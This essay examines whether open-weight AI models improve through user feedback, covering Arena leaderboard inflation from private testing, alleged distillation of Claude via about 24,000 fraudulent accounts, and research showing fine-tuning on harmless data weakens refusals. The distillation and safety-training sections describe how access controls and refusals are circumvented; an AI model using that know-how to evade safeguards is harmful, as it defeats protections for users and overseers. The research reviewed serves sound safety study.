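| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

The improvement over Kimi is largest on Cursor's own test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it nearly disappears if one accepts Moonshot's figure of 73.0. On Terminal-Bench, it is about 11 points even by Moonshot's figure, so the extra training clearly helped.

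It's unclear how much of that came from users. Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated copies of Cursor sessions. The simulations imitate what Cursor's customers ask for, so knowledge of real use shaped them, but the report doesn't separate that effect from the effect of more training. Cursor estimates that 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 went into this additional training rather than into training Kimi itself.

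### What Moonshot got in return

When the news about Composer 2 broke, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moonshot therefore probably received money, though its statement doesn't include the terms. It also got publicity, and both Moonshot and its competitors can read Cursor's technical report. The report includes an experiment that should interest any laboratory, in which versions of a small Qwen model that predicted code better after continued pre-training also did better after reinforcement learning.

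No public evidence shows that Moonshot received the users' sessions or the improved weights. Composer 2.5 is available only through Cursor, according to Cursor's *Composer*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the company and SpaceXAI trained that model on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including developers' exchanges with agents. Some of those exchanges presumably involved Composer, so users of a Kimi derivative probably helped train a competitor to Kimi.

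Moonshot has since asked for more, mainly money, through Kimi K3's license terms for large businesses. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) treats these terms as a sign that Chinese AI companies are turning toward sustainable revenue. A model developer could also use its license to ask for usage data, but an application company would have trouble agreeing, because its customers' code is confidential and its usage data is one of its main advantages over competitors.

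### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets laboratories watch people compare their models without building a popular product. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. Arena also tests unreleased models under code names. According to Arena, this gives visitors a say in "which models move forward".

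Arena calculates ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the result is 50%. If A leads by 100 points, it is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. The software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models can be compared even if they were never matched against each other.

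The votes measure what visitors like, which includes length and formatting. Arena corrects for this with style control, which it made the default in May 2025. Lambert and Brand added 59.2 points to earlier scores to make them comparable with later ones, an adjustment larger than the gap between many neighboring models.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

In April 2025, researchers from Cohere, several universities and Ai2 accused Arena of favoring a few large companies. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), examined data covering two million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 including those on Arena's separate image leaderboard. The researchers found no private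 tests by academic laboratories. Cohere competes with these companies and submits its own models to Arena, a connection the paper discloses.

A small example shows why this inflates scores. Suppose a model's true rating is 1200, but because of chance in the voting, a test gives either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. A company that tests once gets 1200 on average. A company that tests two identical copies and publishes the better score gets 1210 unless both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is therefore

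¾ × 1210 + ¼ × 1190 = 1205

It has gained five points without improving anything. Real errors follow something closer to a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring of several identical copies is about 6 points with two copies, 15 with ten copies and 20 with 27 copies.

Singh and colleagues tested how far chance alone could move a model in Arena's rankings by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, so chance alone put four other models between them. The gap gives the higher-scoring copy an expected win rate of only 52.4% against the other, and it is well within the margins of error of about 20 points each.

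Companies usually test versions that really differ. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The paper also simulates testing more versions, but its results are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Part of the gain is real, because the company has found a version that voters prefer. Every laboratory has to choose among candidates before a release, and using votes to do so is reasonable. But the score misleads readers who compare it with that of a competitor that tested only one version.

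The version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on Arena was one Meta had specially tuned to please human voters. The weights on Hugging Face were different, so anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its ranking got a model the voters had not seen. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was a special one, and promised to add the downloadable version.

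### Who gets the data from Arena

A model's maker can also learn from the requests that Arena's visitors type. If the maker runs the model on its own servers, it receives every request that Arena sends to the model. If a third party hosts the model, as often happens with open weights, the host receives those requests instead, and the maker has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving its model.

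Closed models also took part in more contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that closed models received 61.4% of the data, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, usually without announcing it, and 64% of the models it removed without notice were open-weight or open-source.

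To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model several times on the same amount of data, changing only the share that came from Arena. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. It improved little on other tasks, so a laboratory with plenty of Arena data can climb the leaderboard without making its model much better elsewhere.

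### Arena's reply

Arena answered that it publishes scores only for models that companies release, so nobody can report just the highest number from a private test. Willison objected that this doesn't address the complaint, since a company can use the scores to choose which model to release. That objection seems right. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes a better argument, that the bias shrinks as new votes arrive, and also disputes several of the paper's other claims. Suppose a model with a true rating of 1200 gets a lucky 1220 from its first 2,000 votes. Another 2,000 typical votes would bring it down to about 1210, and 18,000 would bring it to about 1202. By then, though, the company has already launched the model and received press coverage.

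Arena promised to say publicly that all companies may test several versions. It also promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the company tested more than ten versions at once. A company that tests exactly ten avoids the label and, on the assumptions above, still gains about 15 points from luck at first. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit of perhaps three versions and permanent publication of every score.

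Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, provides a public list of retired models. According to the policy, public models normally have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions such as new and leading models, and the rating calculation corrects for unequal appearances. This can keep the ratings fair, but the maker of a model that appears more often still gets more data. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* guarantees that at least 20% of contests will involve only public models, so up to 80% can include a model that nobody outside its laboratory can download or buy.

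### Can users pool their feedback?

In *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead proposed a common pool of conversations and ratings that any developer could use, much as programmers share code. People would contribute through models for a particular language or profession, and they would have a reason to continue because the models they used would improve.

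In 2023, more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated conversations for OpenAssistant, which collected about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. But writing practice conversations is work, and volunteers tend to stop. Later projects collected conversations that people were having anyway. LMSYS-Chat-1M, published by the team behind Chatbot Arena, contains a million conversations with 25 models. WildChat, from Ai2 and university researchers, offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to let the researchers publish their chats. It had about a million conversations in 2024 and about 4.8 million in a 2025 version, of which the team released 3.2 million without access restrictions.

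These collections are large by academic standards, but the first version of WildChat contains about two billion tokens, estimated from the averages in its paper, while Cursor collects billions of tokens for each five-hour cycle. WildChat's conversations are with OpenAI's models, so an open-weight developer can learn from them what people ask for, but not where the developer's own model fails.

Privacy makes it hard to publish more conversations. The WildChat team removed names and other identifying details with automatic tools, which miss some of them. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found personally identifying information in 48% of the translation requests they studied and 16% of the code-editing requests. Someone who pastes in a colleague's letter may have agreed to publication, but the colleague hasn't. Once other people have copied a public data set, nobody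 can fully withdraw a conversation from it.

Don-Yehiya's group built a browser extension called ShareLM to give people more control over what they share. Users can rate their conversations with various chatbots and delete private ones before anything leaves their computers. This solves part of the consent problem, but it makes the collection less representative, because people who install the extension aren't typical users and will leave out their most sensitive questions.

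Most published conversations also lack ratings. Arena has released about 1.9 million votes without the text, which is enough to recalculate rankings but not to teach a model to write. It has also released a smaller set of 100,000 votes that includes the requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked for feedback in ordinary chats, such as "no, I meant the other file". As many as 30% of the chats they checked by hand contained explicit feedback. They then automatically extracted hundreds of thousands of examples from more than a million conversations, and training on these examples improved the models they tested. Such comments are easier to collect than ratings, but users complain more readily than they praise, and some are wrong about the correct answer.

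## Do these loops make open models improve faster?

Open-weight models have improved quickly, but it isn't clear that they improve faster than closed ones. The best open-weight models reach a given test score roughly two to five months after the best public closed models, and the lag was in the same range in 2024. Outsiders' methods and reports probably help them keep up, as do the laboratories' own research, competition and, if the accusations of 2026 are true, training on the outputs of closed models. The public record doesn't show how much each contributes.

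### The "no moat" memo and the flywheel

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, an advantage that keeps competitors out. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) named Sernau as its author.

Sernau had been watching what followed the March 3 leak of the weights of Meta's first LLaMA models. By March 12, a programmer had one running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. A day later, another programmer's code could fine-tune it within hours on a single gaming graphics card. Sernau wrote that outsiders were "doing things with $100 and 13B params" that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

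He expected this to continue because adapters are cheap and can build on one another. One person teaches a model to follow instructions, another adds dialogue and a third adds the use of tools. A company that trains a giant new model from scratch loses all those additions. He argued that people who improve small models every day would eventually overtake companies that improve large ones slowly. He thought Meta would gain most, because outsiders working on its architecture had given it "an entire planet's worth of free labor" and it could put their inventions straight into its products.

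Mark Zuckerberg's idea that wider use of Llama makes Llama better is a more modest version of this. It requires only that Meta's next model benefit from outsiders' work, whereas Sernau thought the outsiders' own models could win. In remarks from February 2024, quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Meta Open-Sources Its AI*, Zuckerberg credited "ongoing feedback, scrutiny and development from the community" with making open software safer and cheaper to run. He added that being the industry standard would make it easier for Meta to build new inventions into its products.

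Sernau's version has fared worse. He predicted that the accumulated improvements would make retraining from scratch too costly, but laboratories kept retraining, and users dropped their old adapters and moved to the new models. He correctly predicted that one person could soon customize a capable model at home. Google also did roughly what he recommended when it began publishing the weights of its small Gemma models.

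### What Alpaca and Vicuna had learned

Much of the memo's optimism came from two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on answers generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A group from several universities trained Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Vicuna cost about $300 to train, and its developers announced that it had nearly matched Google's chatbot Bard. They had used GPT-4 to grade the answers, a method that Sernau himself called suspect.

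The evidence from Koala, a Berkeley model, seemed better because people did the grading. They preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, but they chose ChatGPT slightly more often than Koala.

Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, also at Berkeley, tested this kind of imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between the original model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. Crowd workers noticed the confident tone and tidy structure the models had picked up from ChatGPT, but often missed their increased factual errors.

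Adding more imitation data hardly helped, but starting from a larger base model did. This is a serious problem for Sernau's argument, because it means outsiders' progress depended on someone else paying for better pre-training.

Later work made imitation look more powerful. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its much larger R1 model. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. If Qwen had already seen some of the questions, both versions had the same advantage, so the comparison is reasonable.

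The two findings are compatible. Alpaca's data mostly contained finished answers, while R1's showed every step, including mistakes and corrections. Qwen2.5 had also learned far more mathematics than LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues had also found that copying one specific skill worked much better than copying ChatGPT in general. So imitation can transfer real ability, but it needs a strong teacher model and a strong student model, and both come from organizations that can afford pre-training.

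### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a public closed model scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Release of weights | Lag at release |
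|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind on December 3. The leading American open model, Ergo, is about three months further behind.

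Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can finish. Hugging Face's fall report gives two to five months, according to 凤凰网. These measures probably share many public tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be. They also leave out the closed laboratories' unreleased models, which may have reached the same scores earlier.

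An average can hide large differences between fields. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 70%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most other open models scored below 10%. V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's lighter models, which explains some of that gap but surely not all of it.

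### Are open models catching up?

A small lag doesn't mean fast improvement. If open models always reach a level L days after closed ones, and L stays constant, the two groups are improving at the same speed. Open models improve faster only while L shrinks. The relative speed over a period of T days is

(T + L₁ − L₂) / T

where L₁ is the lag at the start and L₂ the lag at the end. From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, T is about 650 days and the lag fell from 130 to 64. The result is 716/650, so open models moved about 10% faster than closed ones. But if the period begins with Llama 3.1 405B, the lag fell by only seven days in more than two years, and the difference in speed is under 1%.

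Epoch AI's scores allow another comparison, between successive models from the same company:

| Company | Models compared | Days between | ECI gain | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closed) | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | 161 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic (closed) | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 143 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Zhipu (open) | GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.1 | 189 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Moonshot (open) | Kimi K2 Thinking to K2.6 | 165 | 6.0 | 1.1 |

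The open companies don't stand out. The figures are rough, since each score has a margin of error of several points and the pace depends on which models are compared. Three months before GPT-5.1, GPT-5 had already scored slightly higher, and counting from GPT-5 instead would cut OpenAI's pace to about 1.0 points a month.

Mozilla's analysis is the best evidence that open models are catching up with closed ones. It uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. With open models 4.4 months behind, closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction,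 and the growth rates are fitted to so few models that the next few releases could easily change them. If the trend holds, it would show that open models improve faster, but not necessarily because of their users.

### Do more derivatives lead to better models?

Zuckerberg's claim suggests a test. If modified versions and the feedback around them greatly improve a company's next model, the companies with the most derivatives should pull ahead.

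Llama is the clearest example of these loops failing. In August 2024 people were making more derivatives of Meta's models than of anyone else's. The following January, Zuckerberg said Llama 3 had been meant to make open models competitive and "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Llama 4 did not lead, and developers increasingly modified Qwen instead. In April 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open model released 12 days later, scored 151.6. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer. According to Fortune (2026), Llama had brought Meta influence over other developers, while competitors earned more by selling access to their models.

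Very few people modify DeepSeek's and Moonshot's large models, yet these have been among the best open models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, just above the 145.8 of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. On April 20, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2. Alibaba's models have far more derivatives than Moonshot's, but this gave Alibaba no visible advantage, though all these differences are within the margins of error.

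A defender of the flywheel can fairly answer that most Qwen derivatives come from small models, so any benefit would appear in Alibaba's next small models rather than in its largest, and top scores can't settle the question. The defender can also say that a company can benefit from outsiders without having many derivatives itself, because useful ideas spread beyond the company whose model people were modifying. DeepSeek used YaRN, which hobbyists and academics had developed on Llama, and Mistral used corrections to DeepSeek's training method that others had tested on Qwen.

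I find that second answer convincing as an account of how methods spread, but it weakens the claim about speed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read the same papers and forum posts. If everyone learns from the community, its work may improve all models without bringing open models any closer to closed ones.

### What six weeks of attention mean

The thesis also depends on outsiders staying with a model long enough to find its flaws. Of the 1,122,334 models that Choksi and colleagues examined, only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes. On average, discussion of a model lasted 43.49 days and involved 1.96 people.

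Popular models lost their communities too. For models with at least ten contributors, Choksi and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of weeks in a model's history:

τ = (pairs in which the later week was busier − pairs in which it was quieter) / all pairs

A τ of −0.3 means that the later week was quieter in 65% of the pairs of weeks, excluding ties. Models with more than 100 contributors generally had a τ below −0.3, so activity declined most steadily in the largest communities. In open-source software, by contrast, popular projects usually last longer.

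The people stayed on the Hub. Choksi and colleagues followed discussion of models in MLX, Apple's format, and found that it moved from each new release to the next. They call such communities nomadic. Between the first three months of their data and the last three, comments on the whole Hub grew by 769%, while the average number of comments per model changed little, from 2.61 to 2.75.

Hugging Face repeats the six-week figure and concludes that a company needs frequent updates to stay relevant, citing DeepSeek's run of releases as an example. On this reading, a model's short life is a sign of fast iteration. Moonshot released K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 about 12 weeks apart. If most comments arrive in the first six weeks, its staff have another six to act on them. In that time they can repair a template or add training examples for a common failure, but it is probably too late to change the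 next model's pre-training. Users also learn a model's faults and can quickly check whether the next release has fixed them.

Choksi and colleagues instead see little lasting collaboration. Outsiders' proposed changes mostly concern documentation, and few people stay long enough to become maintainers or agree on rules. They found exceptions such as Geneformer, a model for genetic data whose users contribute technical changes. Its maintainer answers questions and its training process is open, whereas most laboratories offer outsiders much less to work with.

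The two readings suit different versions of the thesis. For a company that wants bug reports, a few busy weeks can be enough. But Sernau's argument depended on improvements accumulating on the same model for years, and the data are strong evidence against that.

The six-week average is probably somewhat too low. The data end on December 10, 2024, so a model published that November could show at most about six weeks of discussion, even if people kept discussing it after that date. Many of the models were that new because the Hub was growing rapidly. The study also covers image and speech models and leaves out Discord and Reddit, where some of the most persistent groups meet.

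### Computing power and competition

If computing power decided everything, the companies that spend the most on training would have the best models, and open models would fall further behind as the spending gap grew. Epoch AI's estimates support only part of this. The table gives training computation in units of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations:

| Model | Weights | Release | Computation | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
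| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about one eleventh of the computation. DeepSeek gained about four points between May and December 2025 with only 5% more computation. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but the difference in computation would still be large even if they were off by a factor of three.

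Greater computing power may explain why closed laboratories usually reach a given level of capability first, but not how open ones follow so closely with much less. Better methods and data must account for much of that, whether they come from a laboratory's own staff, published research or a competitor's outputs. Following also costs less, because the leader pays for many failed experiments, and others can skip most of them once it has shown that something works. Estimates for a single training run don't include those experiments.

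Companies that compete should release models often and respond quickly to rivals, and developers of open models have done both. Zhipu released four GLM models between the end of September 2025 and early April 2026. After DeepSeek-R1's success in January 2025, Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent released eight or nine times as many models as before. But closed companies compete just as hard, so a company evidently doesn't need derivatives to work at this pace. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 in a little over five months and kept the weights private.

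Subsidies may also matter. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) notes that volunteers can contribute labor to a software project, but someone has to pay for the hardware and electricity needed to train a model. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, suspects that Chinese industrial policy covers part of this cost, but says it is hard for outsiders to tell how much Chinese laboratories depend on the state.

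### Did open laboratories copy closed models?

The most contested explanation is distillation from closed models. The most detailed accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says that three Chinese laboratories got access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and held more than 16 million exchanges with the model:

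| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |

In some requests, Claude had to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. This produces worked solutions like those that helped Qwen so much in DeepSeek's own experiment. In others, Claude had to grade answers against a list of criteria, and a laboratory can use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

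Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure behind the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same behavior. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in making these claims, since it competes with the companies and used the same announcement to argue for controls on chip exports.

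In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

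Some of the doubts concern timing. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 came out around June 9, and Moonshot had unveiled K3 by July 23. If Fable 5 was the source, Moonshot had at most about six weeks to collect its answers and train on them, which would be enough time for some post-training but not for a new pre-training run. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, so the dates don't disprove the accusation.

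Distillation fits some of the evidence. A laboratory that learns from a competitor's public model has to wait for its release, collect its answers and train on them, so it will tend to stay a few months behind. It should do best on the skills it copied and worse elsewhere. Open models' near-parity in coding and weakness in science fit this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if the laboratories had concentrated on coding because customers pay for it.

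Other evidence fits less well. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot had over 20 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released within a month of each other in late 2025, scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index. The number of exchanges is a crude measure, since a few good examples can improve a model more than many poor ones, and some of the data may have gone into later models. Developers also can't learn from Claude's answers how Anthropic designed or optimized the network, so Moonshot's attention mechanism for K3 and its work on the Muon training algorithm have to come from its own staff and published research.

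Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from Claude. Its evidence makes large-scale copying likely but doesn't measure the benefit. To measure it, someone would have to post-train the same original model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results. Artzi notes that if the claims are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, open models could keep up only as long as closed companies kept paying for the research and failed to block the copying.

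### What would show the effect of openness

Distillation, cheaper imitation of published ideas, strong research with fewer chips, or help from thousands of outsiders could each explain a steady lag of a few months. These can all operate at once, and they affect one another. For example, a better model attracts more derivatives, so if derivatives and quality are correlated, either could be the cause.

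Changes in a company's policy are a better test than comparisons between companies. Baidu and MiniMax switched from favoring closed models to open ones in 2025, while Meta went from open to closed and back. A researcher could measure how much each company's rate of improvement changed after the switch, then subtract the change in rate over the same months at similar companies that kept their policy. If openness speeds up improvement, the companies that opened their models should gain on the others after a delay of at least one release.

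Even this would need care, because companies don't change policy at random. Baidu opened up just after DeepSeek's success, when it also had strong reason to spend more on its models. A single laboratory could run a cleaner experiment by taking two similar small models, publishing the weights of only one, and giving both teams the same budget for the next version. It would also have to keep the private model's team from reading what outsiders wrote about the public one, which may be the hardest part.

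## What happens to safety training when others modify a model?

Changes that make an open-weight model more useful can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests, even when the person modifying the model doesn't intend this. Some fine-tuned models refuse about as often as their originals, while others lose most of their refusals after one pass through a harmless data set. Four-bit quantization barely changes the average refusal rate in most tests, but it can change many individual answers.

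### Why refusals are fragile

A model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, including things that people could misuse. Safety training mainly changes when the model will share that knowledge. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on questions about culture after each training stage. The model refused more of the sensitive questions with each stage, but its answers to the rest didn't become less accurate. If safety training had erased knowledge, accuracy should have fallen too.

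*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed with Llama 2 and Gemma models that much of the effect is in the opening words of an answer. The rest of the response follows almost automatically from an opening such as "I can't help with that" or "Sure", so a modest change at the first token can decide whether the model refuses or answers. For example, if a model begins with a refusal 98% of the time, the odds of refusal are 49 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 3.9. If fine-tuning lowers that logarithm by 3, the odds fall to about 2.4 to 1, and the model refuses only 71% of the time.

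Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to prevent such a shift, because it rewards only the desired responses in the new data. If the data contain no harmful requests, two versions of the model can get the same score even if only one of them still refuses such requests. Nearly every example also rewards the model for starting to answer immediately.

Laboratories can extend the effect of safety training further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimization (DPO) with a version that presents the training examples in stages. On the study's own scale, the standard method suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of harmful answers by an average of 3.3, and the staged method suppressed it by 9.0.

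### How harmless data weakened Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early measurements. The researchers collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

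The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on popular, harmless data sets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images.

| Training data | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
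| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | not tested | not tested |

In the first row, Llama 2's fully harmful answers rose from one to 53. GPT-3.5 got worse by more points than Llama 2, even though OpenAI kept the weights and ran the training on its own machines. The weakness therefore comes from fine-tuning rather than open weights. However, a company that runs the training can test the modified model before anyone uses it.

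Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, probably because they produce larger and less stable changes to the weights. Extra passes through the data didn't reliably increase it. Refusals of requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most consistently, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the laboratories' safety data covered these subjects less thoroughly.

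They also found that someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can do so quickly and cheaply.

### What tests of newer models show

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training in later models too. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for measuring and repairing this damage, reports on 16 models fine-tuned by training adapters for one pass over harmless data, using several original models and subjects. Fifteen of the 16 refused less often than their originals across seven tests, and the largest drop was 64.5 percentage points. Both the model and the subject affected the size of the drop, so a developer can't predict how much safety a model will lose just from knowing that the data is medical or mathematical.

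*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after ordinary LoRA training on medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.2% of such questions correctly, but 33% to 38% of harmful requests succeeded on three safety tests.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning weakens refusals simply by damaging the model. It compared fine-tuning with random changes to the model's weights that were equally large in every part of the network. Fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers in Korean by 14.1 points, while the random changes had no detectable effect, so the direction of the changes evidently matters. A second fine-tune, on news summaries, raised the rate by 4.5 points even though it made the model better at its task. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's refusals are intact because its performance has improved.

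Language also makes a difference. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small Gemma 3 model fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as the original did. A developer who tested safety only in English could miss this increase.

Most of these experiments use fine-tunes that researchers made for the purpose. Researchers have also compared published derivatives with their general-purpose counterparts, mainly in medicine, where the results are less alarming. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 such pairs by how often the models complied with instructions that would be unsafe for a robot caring for patients to follow. The medical model was safer in seven pairs, as expected by chance. UltraMedical's versions of Llama were consistently safer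 than the originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

Medical fine-tuning can change the kinds of mistakes a model makes even when average risk scores are similar. The six models in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) all had average risk scores between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the medical models BioMistral and OpenBioLLM mentioned high-risk medicines less often than the general models, and their overconfident claims were more severe. For a patient, confident bad advice may be worse than an unnecessary mention of a drug.

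*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that one medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. For example, changing a patient's demographic details led to biased judgments in 13 of 40 cases, compared with 6 of 40 for the original. With so few cases, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the consistency across measures is more persuasive than this single comparison.

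There seem to be no comparable tests of published legal or coding derivatives. In a controlled experiment, *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) found that training on a set of programming examples made a model better at Python but increased its stereotype bias.

### Can anyone trust small differences in safety scores?

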